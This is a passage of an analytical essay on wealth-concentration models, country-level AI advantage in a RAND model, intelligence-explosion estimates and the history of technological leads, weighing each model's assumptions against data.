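This result doesn't show that poor Americans were literally paying the rich. The model gives everyone the same expected return and saving habits, so any advantage the rich have in either lowers the estimate of t. Suppose the true reallocation rate is 0.02, and someone with ten times the average wealth earns a return 2 percentage points higher than other people do. She loses 1.8 percent of her wealth to reallocation and gains an extra 2 percent from her higher return, so her wealth grows faster than the average. A researcher who assumed equal returns would conclude that reallocation was slightly negative.

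Basing v on the Dow's volatility is also open to criticism, because v is supposed to measure luck that differs between people, and a rise in the Dow lifts everyone who owns an index fund by the same percentage. Berman and colleagues report that any fixed value between 0.1 and 0.2 gives similar results, but the right value for many households may be lower. Economists also dispute how much American wealth concentration rose, and a smaller rise would bring the estimates of t closer to zero.

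The finding is best read as a measure of how fast the wealthiest were pulling away, whatever the cause. It is good evidence that the United States was not near a steady state in 2012. Even at the highest estimated rate, the simulated distribution would have needed about 50 years to settle, and the actual rate never stayed constant for that long.

### Few trading partners

The physicists Bouchaud and Mézard interpret the pull toward the average as trade. People spend part of their wealth on what others produce, so money flows from the rich to everyone else. If everyone trades with everyone, the tail exponent is always above 1, and no individual holds a noticeable share of a large population's wealth. *Fluctuations and multifractality in stochastic models of interface growth and population dynamics* (2026) restates this result.

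The exponent can fall below 1 when each person trades with only a few others. Wealth then condenses, so a handful of people hold a large fraction of the total however large the population is. In Bouchaud and Mézard's simulations with an average of four trading partners, wealth condensed once 2t/v² fell below about 0.3. With v² at 0.04, the threshold is a reallocation rate of about 0.006. At a rate of 0.002, the top 1 percent would therefore hold most wealth if everyone traded with everyone, but a few individuals would hold most of it if people averaged four trading partners.

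*Bouchaud-Mézard model on a random network* (2012) defines condensation more loosely, so that it begins at an exponent of 2. The paper likewise finds that, to avoid condensation, people on a network need to trade more than the simple formula implies.

These models mostly assume that trade runs equally in both directions. An economy where almost everyone buys from a few AI companies that buy little in return would be very different, and Bouchaud and Mézard say the general case of unequal trade is largely unknown.

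### Inherited luck

A Pareto tail can come from lifelong luck as well as yearly luck, as in a 2011 model by the economists Jess Benhabib, Alberto Bisin and Shenghao Zhu. As Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2020) summarize it in *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, each household draws a rate of return and an earning ability at birth and keeps both for life. Children's returns partly resemble their parents'. In the model, differences in returns and their persistence across generations produce the thick upper tail, while differences in earnings contribute much less.

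A simplified version shows how sensitive the result is. Suppose that in each generation a family's fortune, relative to the average, either doubles or halves, and every heir adds some savings from work. If k is the chance of doubling, the tail exponent is log₂((1 − k)/k).

| Chance that a fortune doubles | Tail exponent | Top 1% share, Pareto shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 2 | 10% |
| 1 in 4 | 1.6 | 18% |
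| 1 in 3 or more | 1 or less | No limit below 100% |

Most families lose ground in every row, but a small rise in the chance of doubling is enough to turn a moderately unequal steady state into one where a few dynasties own nearly everything. The heirs' savings from work are also essential, because they keep a family's wealth from shrinking toward nothing after several bad generations.

Benhabib, Bisin and Zhu prove that the distribution of wealth can be stable despite inheritance and unequal returns if returns, saving and taxes stay within certain bounds. Berman and colleagues quote them as imposing assumptions "that guarantee the existence and uniqueness" of a steady state. The proof therefore doesn't show that real economies reach one, and there is no guarantee that an economy transformed by AI would stay within the required bounds.

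### Why the top pulled away so fast

Random income shocks change inequality too slowly to explain the recent rise in top American incomes. The top 1 percent's share of income has grown by at least 5 percentage points since the 1970s. In *The Dynamics of Inequality*, Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues (2016) tried to reproduce this rise with a standard model in which income grows randomly and new workers replace those who retire. They raised the variance of permanent income shocks from 0.01 to 0.025, starting in 1973, but the simulated top share barely moved compared with the real one. The model came closer to matching data on wages alone, but still produced too small a rise.

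However, a change in how much luck affects growth takes a long time to reach the top of the distribution. Random growth makes someone extremely rich only after a long series of good years, so the change affects the moderately rich first and the very rich much later. Gabaix and colleagues calculated that the income distribution as a whole moves halfway to its new steady state in about 20 years, and that the far upper tail takes up to 100. They say this slowness is equally a problem for models of wealth.

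They found two changes that make the model fast enough. One is type dependence, in which some people, such as founders of successful companies, have much faster income growth than others for a while. The model matched the observed rise when they widened the growth gap between fast and slow earners from 5 to 13 percentage points a year and had the fast phase last six years on average. They had no precise estimate of how long such phases last, and they call the exercise suggestive.

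The other change is scale dependence, in which growth depends on how much a person already has. Suppose a new technology raises every income to the power 1.25. An income of 10 becomes about 18, and an income of 1,000 becomes about 5,600. The tail exponent drops from 2 to 1.6 immediately, because the change does not depend on runs of good luck.

Scale dependence is much closer to compounding than luck is, since being ahead is what produces the extra growth. If it applies to wealth and persists, it also changes the condition for a steady state. Suppose very rich people earn e more per year than the average owner, and that this advantage stops growing above some level of wealth. In the reallocation model, the tail exponent then becomes

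1 + 2(t − e)/v²

This extension follows from the model's equation but does not appear in these papers. With v² at 0.04 and t at 0.02, a return advantage for the rich of 1 percentage point lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.5, and an advantage of 2 points eliminates the steady state. A steady state therefore requires t to be larger than the return advantage, not just positive. If that advantage kept growing with the size of a fortune, no fixed t would be enough.

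### Whether richer people earn higher returns

Norway taxes wealth, so its tax office records what residents own as well as what they earn. Fagereng and colleagues used these records for every taxpayer from 2004 to 2015. The average return on net worth was 3.8 percent after inflation. Among people with positive net worth, returns rose steadily with wealth, and fastest at the very top. The annual return at the 90th percentile of wealth was 18 percentage points higher than at the 10th, or 10 points higher after tax.

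Much of that gap comes from people at the bottom, who have high-interest debts and little else, so it greatly overstates a billionaire's advantage over a millionaire. The evidence that some people persistently earn higher returns is more informative. Wealth, risk and other observable characteristics explained about a third of the variation in returns, and allowing each person a fixed advantage or disadvantage raised this to a half. The differences appeared even in insured bank deposits, which carry no risk. Parents with higher returns also tended to have children with higher returns, although the children of parents with the very highest returns tended to fall back toward the average.

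Bach, Calvet and Sodini (2020), in *Rich Pickings?*, studied all Swedish households from 2000 to 2007. They estimated the return each household could expect from the assets it held, because averages of past returns over a few years are noisy. They also measured idiosyncratic volatility, the part of risk specific to a household's own assets, which v is meant to capture.

| Position in the Swedish wealth distribution | Expected return above the risk-free rate | Idiosyncratic volatility |
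|---|---|---|
| Second tenth from the bottom | 0.4% | – |
| 30th to 90th percentile | 4.5–5% | About 6–8% |
| Top 0.01% | 8.3% | 27.5% |

Both countries' data show that richer people earn higher returns, but the researchers disagree about why. Bach and colleagues attribute nearly all of the difference to risk. Rich Swedes held more shares and private companies, and they were no better than anyone else at picking them. Larger American foundations also earned higher returns over 28 years, and their exposure to the stock market fully accounted for the difference. This counts against Piketty's view that large university endowments earn more because they have better managers.

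Fagereng and colleagues give skill and financial knowledge a larger role, partly because they valued private companies from tax and accounting records, while Bach and colleagues used the prices of similar listed firms. Norwegian households also own fewer listed shares and funds, worth 7.6 percent of national output compared with 34.3 percent in Sweden, so market risk explains less there.

A higher return raises the top share whether it rewards skill or risk. Bach and colleagues found that returns alone accounted well for the changes in Swedish top wealth shares between 2000 and 2007. But the reason for the higher return matters a great deal for whether particular rich people stay ahead. A volatility of 27.5 percent reduces the growth of the median fortune by about 3.8 points a year, from 8.3 percent to about 4.5 percent, which is almost the same as for a middle-class household. On these figures,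 the very rich pull ahead as a group but a typical member does not, because the group's advantage comes from a few very large winners.

The Swedish premium is 3 to 4 percentage points higher at the top than in the middle, a difference larger than any reallocation rate that Berman and colleagues found for the United States. This difference can't be used directly as e in the formula, because rich people also spend, give money away and pay taxes, but it is large enough that a steady state can't be taken for granted. Among Swedish twins, the richer twin's expected return was higher by as much as the gap in wealth would predict in the general population. Upbringing and genes therefore don't explain why returns rise with wealth, though twins' returns were also similar to each other.

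### Top shares in 2026

The richest 1 percent held 30.8 percent of American household wealth in the third quarter of 2024 and 31.7 percent a year later, according to the official FRED series *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*. By November 2026 their share had reached 32.5 percent, the highest since the Federal Reserve's records began in 1989, while the bottom half held 2.3 percent (Beren 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*).

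The gap is also widening within the top 1 percent. *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026) calculates from the same Federal Reserve data that the average household in the top 0.1 percent is worth $204 million. That is 7.7 times the average for the rest of the top 1 percent, up from 6.2 times at the end of 2019.

These figures imply a tail exponent of about 1.5 in mid-2026, down from about 1.6 at the end of 2019. With v² at 0.04, a steady-state exponent of 1.5 corresponds to a reallocation rate of 0.01. At that rate, the distribution would take most of a century to adjust, but this change took six and a half years, so ordinary luck is an unlikely cause.

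The assets rich people own are a better explanation. More than half of the assets of the top 0.1 percent are stocks and mutual funds, and AI and technology companies have driven much of the rise in stock prices. According to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026), stocks made up a record 33 percent of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 percent at the peak of the internet boom in 2000. This is a kind of scale dependence, because a rising market multiplies large fortunes by more than small ones.

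Wealth concentration could also reverse. The ratio between the top 0.1 percent and the rest of the top 1 percent reached 6.5 in early 1998, fell to about 5 by early 2003, and climbed to 6.3 before the financial crisis. The top 1 percent's share had leveled off in the late 2010s and early 2020s, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026). The economist Eric Zwick told Osmonbekov that the present split looks to him like the result of specific recent shocks rather than a deep structural change.

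Zwick also noted that the data count whoever is in the top 0.1 percent in a given quarter and don't follow the same households over time. Some of the gains went to people who have only recently become so rich. The Spokesman-Review's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* (2026) reports that Elon Musk became the first trillionaire in June 2026, when his rocket and AI company SpaceX went public. A top share of 32.5 percent could occur with either a stable elite or rapid turnover, but individual leads would last only if the elite were stable.

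### What AI could change

In the reallocation model, long-run concentration depends on t, v and any advantage the rich have in returns. Nobody has measured AI's effect on these numbers, so the table, which uses the Pareto shortcut, only illustrates how much each one matters.

| Case | t | v² | Advantage of the rich | Tail exponent | Top 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 | 2 | 10% |
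| Savings from wages disappear | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0 | 1.5 | 22% |
| Returns vary far more | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.1 | 66% |
| Everything happens ten times as fast | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 2 | 10% |
| Rich earn 1 point more | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 22% |
| Rich earn 2 points more | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | None | Rises toward 100% |

The loss of wages pushes most clearly toward concentration. If everyone saves the same amount from their pay each year and the total equals 1 percent of all wealth, these savings narrow relative gaps exactly as a reallocation rate of 0.01 would. Full automation would remove this effect. A basic income could replace it, but only if people saved some of the money.

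Faster growth need not change the steady state, because concentration depends on the ratio of t to v². If both rise tenfold, the distribution keeps its shape and people move through it ten times as fast. But some of the forces behind t are tied to human lifespans. Families divide estates once a generation, however quickly AI companies rise and fall. If investment speeds up and inheritance doesn't, v² grows relative to t, and wealth becomes more concentrated. This would happen quickly, since positions in the third row of the table reshuffle in about 17 years.

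AI could raise or lower volatility. A race in which a few companies win everything would raise it, especially for founders and employees with most of their wealth in one firm. Cheap, competent advice might lower it by persuading people to spread their investments. That advice could also shrink the advantage the rich have in investment returns, though Trammell and Patel doubt that the advantage would disappear.

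Growiec and colleagues leave these effects out. They assume inequality among the owners of each kind of asset stays constant, and attribute rising inequality to the shift of income from labor to capital and AI. Recent American data suggest this assumption understates the rise in inequality, at least during a boom, because ownership has been growing more concentrated even though machines have not yet taken over most work.

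## When feedback outruns imitation

Taxes, inheritance and spending pull large fortunes back toward the average. Imitation similarly narrows gaps between countries, so a lead lasts only if something widens it faster than the follower can copy. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for RAND, models this contest between a leading bloc and a following one, each made up of one or more countries.

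He distinguishes a first-mover advantage, a temporary head start, from a decisive economic advantage, in which economic feedback keeps widening the lead until the follower cannot restore the balance. Whether a bloc's lead fades or becomes decisive depends on the strength of the feedback rather than the size of the lead.

### Three gaps

The technology gap compares how good the two blocs' AI is, the deployment gap how widely they use it, and the hardware gap how much equipment they have for running it. Sytsma measures each gap as the logarithm of the ratio between the blocs, so when a gap doubles, the ratio is squared. A threefold lead, for example, becomes ninefold.

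Once the head start is over, the gaps change each year by these amounts:

- Technology gap: β × deployment gap − f × technology gap
- Deployment gap: ρ × technology gap − d × deployment gap
- Hardware gap: μ × income gap − h × hardware gap

β is learning from use, since a bloc that runs more AI gathers more data and experience for improving it. ρ measures how much better AI leads people to use more of it, and μ how much extra hardware a richer bloc builds. The rates f, d and h are how fast each lead fades as the follower copies, adopts and builds.

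Hardware can also limit deployment. If the leader's deployment gap is larger than its hardware gap, a further term shrinks the deployment gap, and the leader learns only from the AI it can run.

When investment adjusts quickly, the income ratio between two blocs equals their technology ratio times their deployment ratio. A bloc with AI twice as good as its rival's and deployment three times as high therefore has six times the income. If investment adjusts slowly, the income gap takes longer to reach that size.

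### When a lead stops fading

With enough hardware, a lead grows if

β × ρ > f × d

Suppose the technology and deployment gaps both fade at a rate of 0.2 a year, which on its own would halve them in about three and a half years. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the gaps take about seven years to halve. If both are 0.3, the gaps double in about seven years. The table starts with a twofold lead in both technology and deployment.

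| β and ρ | Technology ratio at start | After 7 years | After 14 years | After 21 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |

The deployment ratio follows the same path, so in the last row the income ratio rises from 4 to 256 in 14 years. Sytsma calls this loop a development flywheel. It can make a lead compound even when the follower keeps copying and AI does not speed up AI research.

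When hardware is scarce, the leader can still pull away by reinvesting its higher income in hardware that the follower can't afford. The condition is then

β × μ > f × (h − μ)

If f and h are 0.2 and β is 0.3, μ has to be above 0.08 for feedback to outrun imitation. Sytsma's range for μ ends at 0.1, which he equates with a bloc spending 10 percent of its output on AI infrastructure every year, comparable to a wartime mobilization. Worldwide, that spending was heading toward about 1 percent of output in 2026. Even with μ at 0.1, the gaps in this example would take about 23 years to double. If learning from use were stronger, with β at 1, a μ of just over 0.03 would be enough.

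AI that speeds up AI research can make f negative, so that a technology lead widens by itself. Sytsma's self-improvement term is f with its sign reversed. Within his ranges, any positive value of this term makes the leader pull away, whatever the values of β, ρ and μ.

### What the simulations found

Most of these numbers are unknown, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He gave the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months and simulated both blocs for 20 years.

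| Head start | Investment adjusts | Lead fades | Lead grows, income gap under 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Quickly | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slowly | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 6 months | Quickly | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 6 months | Slowly | 22% | 33% | 45% |
| 12 months | Quickly | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 12 months | Slowly | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | Quickly | 22% | 16% | 62% |
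| 24 months | Slowly | 20% | 21% | 58% |

A longer head start makes a hundredfold gap more likely but hardly changes how often the lead fades, because that depends on the feedback.

A hundredfold gap is extreme, because a leader starting from equality would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for 20 years to reach it. In the other runs where the lead grows, the average income gap after 20 years is only 1.3-fold. A gap that size takes about 1.3 points of extra growth a year and is too small to call dominance.

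Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) had a positive self-improvement term and took about ten years on average to get there. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, which generally took longer, and the development flywheel drove two. Sytsma explains that a flywheel usually runs into hardware limits as deployment grows, and reinvestment then takes over.

### How the chosen ranges shape the results

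Sytsma's range for the self-improvement term runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so the term is positive in about 62 percent of draws. This range alone therefore makes the leader pull away in most runs, whatever the other parameter values.

When this term is positive, meaning the run includes self-improvement, about 78 percent of runs reach a hundredfold gap. Without self-improvement, about 5 percent do, and the lead fades in more than half. If the term were positive in only a tenth of draws, the overall share reaching a hundredfold gap would drop from 51 percent to about 13 percent. Sytsma describes his results as a map of possibilities, not a forecast, so the percentages should not be read as probabilities.

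The top of the range is also questionable. Sytsma based it on a 2025 paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* The paper estimates that better software has recently doubled what a given amount of compute can achieve about every six months, and that automating AI research could make software progress three to six times as fast. Sytsma took a fourfold speed-up, assumed that half of software progress improves technology in general and that a quarter of the extra speed remains after copying, and got about 0.5.

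But that figure is how much the technology gap would grow each year, whatever its current size, and his model multiplies it by the gap. The two calculations agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. As the gap widens beyond that, the leader's extra growth in the model increases without limit. In terms of dA/dt = c × Aᵖ, he treated evidence for a higher c as evidence for p above 1.

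All these rates also stay fixed for 20 years. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, the gap could settle at a very large but finite size.

### Human labor and trade

The model assumes that AI can replace human labor perfectly. An appendix relaxes this assumption. If people are still useful, a 1 percent lead in deployment adds only q percent to the leader's effective labor, where

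q = nᵉ / (1 + nᵉ)

Here n is the amount of AI labor per unit of human labor. The exponent e is (s − 1)/s, where s is the elasticity of substitution between AI and human labor.

Sytsma concludes that q approaches 1 as AI labor becomes plentiful, which would restore the full feedback, but this is true only if s is above 1. As n goes from 1 to 100, q rises from 0.5 to 0.91 if s is 2, but falls from 0.5 to 0.01 if s is 0.5. So if some human tasks hold back everything else, as in Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model, extra AI would do less and less to widen the income gap.

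The blocs also don't trade in goods or AI services, and the fading rates include the effects of all copying. Hardware depends only on a bloc's own income, so a follower that makes essential chipmaking machines gains no bargaining power from them. Sytsma acknowledges that a follower might benefit from buying the leader's AI, but might then have less reason to develop its own. Trade could therefore narrow the income gap while making the technology gap last longer.

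### Whether AI speeds up AI research enough

Most of the hundredfold gaps depend on self-improvement, so whether that term is realistic matters more than anything else in the model. The term combines how much a better AI system speeds up the leader's research with how quickly the follower copies the results.

Suppose AI does all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that lets each chip do twice as much work then doubles the research workforce. Researchers use r for the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last.

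Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts with an estimate of r based on computer vision data and adjusts it step by step.

| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Efficiency gains in training computer vision models | 1.4 |
| Better software also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
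| Researchers get no larger computers to find new methods on | 1.7 |
| Gains get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Forethought estimates r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and puts the chance that progress speeds up after full automation at about 60 percent. Several of the adjustments behind that estimate are much larger than 0.2, so it is weak evidence that r is above 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) found central values from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research, but warned that the data are poor and called for experiments.

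Forethought's central figures imply a p of 1.05, because more AI labor adds 0.3 to the exponent and the growing difficulty of finding improvements subtracts 0.25. A lead in software would therefore compound, but only barely.

A software lead also wouldn't compound for long. Forethought assumes that r falls as software approaches its limits, and in its central case r drops below 1 after about five months. If two companies had both automated their research and one had software twice as good, its lead would grow to about 2.5 times and then shrink, even if neither copied the other.

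Automating first would matter far more. Forethought's central estimate is that full automation would immediately make software progress eight times as fast. If a company automated six months before its rival, it would make more than four years' worth of software progress at the recent pace during those six months, while the rival made half a year's worth. The rival could then make the same jump and copy some of what the leader had found.

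### Scarce compute

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting. How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Forethought defines full automation as replacing each researcher with 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labor by 900. The table shows how much this increases total research input if compute stays fixed and labor and compute start out equally important.

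| Elasticity of substitution between labor and compute | Research input rises |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 (Forethought's assumption) | 30-fold |
| 2 | 240-fold |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labor and compute were substitutes, which would allow software progress to take off. When they accounted for frontier experiments needing more compute as models grow, labor and compute became complements, which suggests a bottleneck.

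In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on compute mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests. Long training runs can take three months or more, which could also slow progress no matter how many AI researchers a company has.

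If compute is the bottleneck, a lead in AI research depends more on who can buy chips. That would weaken the self-improvement term but make reinvestment in hardware more important. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that individual AI companies already reinvest their revenue in hardware.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe how acceleration could stall. Suppose two necessary parts of training each use half the compute, and AI makes one 100 times as efficient. The total compute needed falls only by about half, because the other part still uses as much as before. Progress would come in a spurt and then slow down unless AI also improved the second part.

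An AI system might also become very good at AI research without becoming equally good at running a factory or treating patients. The leader's technology gap would then widen without producing the income gap in Sytsma's model.

### What AI companies reported in 2026

AI does a large and growing share of the work at leading AI companies. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, report that AI wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. OpenAI and Google also reported using AI in nearly all their technical work.

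These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26 percent of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would finish only about 35 percent faster. AI also helps with work that people still direct, so the gain may be larger. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers could solve in hours or days.

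Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would speed up even if companies added no people or compute. They calculate that this would require each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they roughly estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. On that estimate, the feedback was too weak in September 2026 but getting stronger.

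The same estimate roughly indicates how much a leader gains over its rivals. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before selling it. At the index's recent pace, a six-week lead amounts to about 1.6 points, enough to make a company's research roughly 15 percent more productive than a rival's. Once the model is on sale, the rival can use it too. If the leader never sold its best models and the rival's own were six months behind, the leader's research would be roughly 80 percent more productive.

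The gain from AI-accelerated research depends heavily on whether the leader sells its models. A company whose AI had automated most of its research might decide that keeping its models to itself was worth more than the revenue from selling them.

### When to intervene

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could stop a leader already well ahead. In the runs where the income gap reached a hundredfold, he went back to when it first reached fivefold and changed the model's numbers to represent two policies. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its infrastructure construction. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and purchasing rules to limit how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI.

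| Policy | Strength | Hundredfold gaps averted, with self-improving AI | Hundredfold gaps averted, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

When strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-improving AI and 6.9 years without it.

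The policies do poorly against self-improving AI largely because of how Sytsma defined them. Strong denial lowers the self-improvement term by only 0.06, while the term can be as high as 0.50, so the policy can make the term negative only if it started below 0.06. The results therefore show that a modest slowdown can't stop rapid self-improvement, but not that a policy aimed directly at automated AI research would fail. The high success rates without self-improvement come from only about 80 runs.

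Sytsma's results only partly support his conclusion that early action matters more than forceful action. With self-improving AI, strong denial averted about 25 percent of hundredfold gaps when it began early, roughly twice the share it averted when it began at a fivefold gap. Without self-improvement, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, while going from weak to strong denial tripled the success rate.

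The test also leaves out many of the drawbacks of acting early. It includes only runs that would have ended in a hundredfold gap, so it excludes policies aimed at leads that would have faded anyway. In these runs, the leader never retaliates. Once the follower has only a fifth of the leader's income, it could impose strong restrictions only if it still controlled something the leader needed.

An early response also requires evidence that outsiders mostly don't have. An income gap shows up long after a company has automated its research, so governments would need to watch the research itself. Measuring the feedback requires knowing how much of AI companies' research spending goes to running AI researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on this. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast their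 models are improving. Without such reports, a rival might not learn that a leader had automated its research until the leader released the results.

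## How long leads between rival powers have lasted

Sytsma had to guess how fast a follower in AI would catch up, but historians and economists have measured how fast followers caught up in older technologies. In the table, a lead ends when the first serious rival matches what the leader had achieved.

| Lead | Began | Ended | What ended it | What the leader did with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British industry over the United States and Germany | Late 1700s | Between 1880 and 1900 (US), by 1913 (Germany) | Machines, skilled migrants and British money went abroad | Traded, lent money and built an empire |
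| British dreadnought battleship | December 1906 | October 1909 | German shipyards built their own | Built more of them |
| American atomic bomb | July 1945 | August 1949 | A Soviet program helped by spies | Bombed Japan, then proposed international control |
| American hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | August 1953 or November 1955 | Soviet physicists' work | Built a much larger arsenal |
| American F-22 stealth fighter | 2005 | 2017 at the earliest | China's J-20, with weaker engines | Refused to export it |

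### Short leads in a single weapon

HMS Dreadnought had ten heavy guns instead of the usual four, and its steam turbines made it faster than other battleships. Germany had a comparable ship, the Nassau, in service less than three years later. The new design also made Britain's large fleet of older battleships obsolete, so Britain gave up part of its existing lead. But Britain could build more ships than Germany, and at the Battle of Jutland in 1916 it had 28 dreadnought battleships to Germany's 16.

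The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. The first Soviet bomb closely copied a design that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, had passed to Soviet intelligence. The historian David Holloway judged that Soviet scientists would have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies, which implies that espionage shortened the monopoly by two or three years. The length of the American lead in hydrogen bombs depends on what counts as a match. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion nine months after the first American test, and a two-stage design like the American one three years after it.

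The American lead in numbers lasted much longer, since the Soviet arsenal didn't match the American one in size until the late 1970s. In both arms races the follower soon had a working weapon of its own, but it took decades to match the leader's numbers or never did.

The United States also chose not to use its monopoly to stop the Soviet program. It had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. The American government proposed such control in 1946 without the threat, and the Soviet Union refused. The four years therefore show how long the Soviet Union took to catch up when nobody attacked its laboratories.

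### Britain's industrial lead

Britain led the United States and Germany in industry for most of a century. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain made about 23 percent of the world's manufactured goods in 1880, against 15 percent for the United States. By 1913 the British share had fallen to 14 percent, slightly below Germany's, and the American share had risen to 32 percent.

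The British government tried to prevent copying by barring skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had learned the cotton business as an apprentice, left for the United States anyway in 1789 and built spinning machines there from memory. British machine makers lobbied against the export restrictions because they wanted foreign customers, and British investors later helped pay for American railroads. Davidson expects the same problem in AI, where companies profit from sales that shrink their country's lead.

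Copying was only part of the reason the United States overtook Britain. By 1880 it had more people and far more land and minerals, so it could pass Britain in total output without better methods.

### Why newer weapons are harder to copy

A follower can normally save time and money by copying the leader. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) argues that weapons have become so complex that this advantage has largely disappeared. It compares Germany's quick response to the Dreadnought with China's long struggle to match American stealth fighters.

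Every part of a modern fighter has to be nearly perfect. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli point out that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is too high for a plane with one engine. At the time, China was still behind in jet engines and aerospace software. Much of the necessary skill is tacit: engineers learn it by practice and can't fully explain it. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote former defense secretary Ashton Carter and his coauthors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

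The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that the United States would hardly need export controls if complexity alone kept rivals out. China's lag may therefore reflect legal barriers as well as technical ones. The article also criticizes Gilli and Gilli for saying little about the arms trade, through which even great powers obtain advanced weapons.

Two cases are also weak evidence for a trend. Germany was already Britain's industrial equal in 1906, while China's aircraft industry started far behind America's. China began fitting its own engines to the J-20 in the early 2020s, so this long lead was not fixed.

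### Inventing a technology and putting it to use

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country pulls ahead by spreading a general-purpose technology, one with uses in most industries, through its economy faster than its rivals do. Doing so depends more on training large numbers of ordinary engineers than on having the best scientists. Ding thinks most accounts of rising powers pay too much attention to who invents things.

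Ding examines three periods:

- **Britain after 1780.** France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could build, adapt and repair iron machinery in many trades.
- **The United States after 1870.** Germany led in chemistry and made nearly 90 percent of the world's synthetic dyes before the First World War. The United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories.
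- **Japan in the 1980s.** Japan made about half the world's computer chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, and American businesses put computers to wider use.

Other explanations fit these cases too. The United States had a huge home market, and Japan's economy stalled after a property and stock market crash. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of diffusion from other causes. But Ding's argument is consistent with the arms races, in which the follower soon copied the invention but took far longer to match the leader's use of it. If AI follows the same pattern, a lead of several months in models will matter less than a lead of many years in reorganizing businesses around them.

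### How technology arrived everywhere and incomes still parted

Ding's distinction also shows up in cross-country data. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that, on average, countries adopted them 45 years after their invention, though newer technologies spread faster.

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) separated when a technology arrives from how much people use it. For example, they plotted the number of telephone lines in each country over time, relative to the size of its economy. The curves have much the same shape everywhere. If one country's curve lies to the right of another's, the technology arrived there later, and the horizontal distance between the curves is the difference in adoption lags. If the curve lies lower, the country uses the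 technology less intensively even long after it arrives.

Their data cover 25 technologies, from the spinning machines of 1779 to the internet, in 139 countries. The table shows values calculated from their trend lines. The "Western" group includes Japan.

| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag elsewhere | Intensity of use elsewhere, relative to the West |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
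| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
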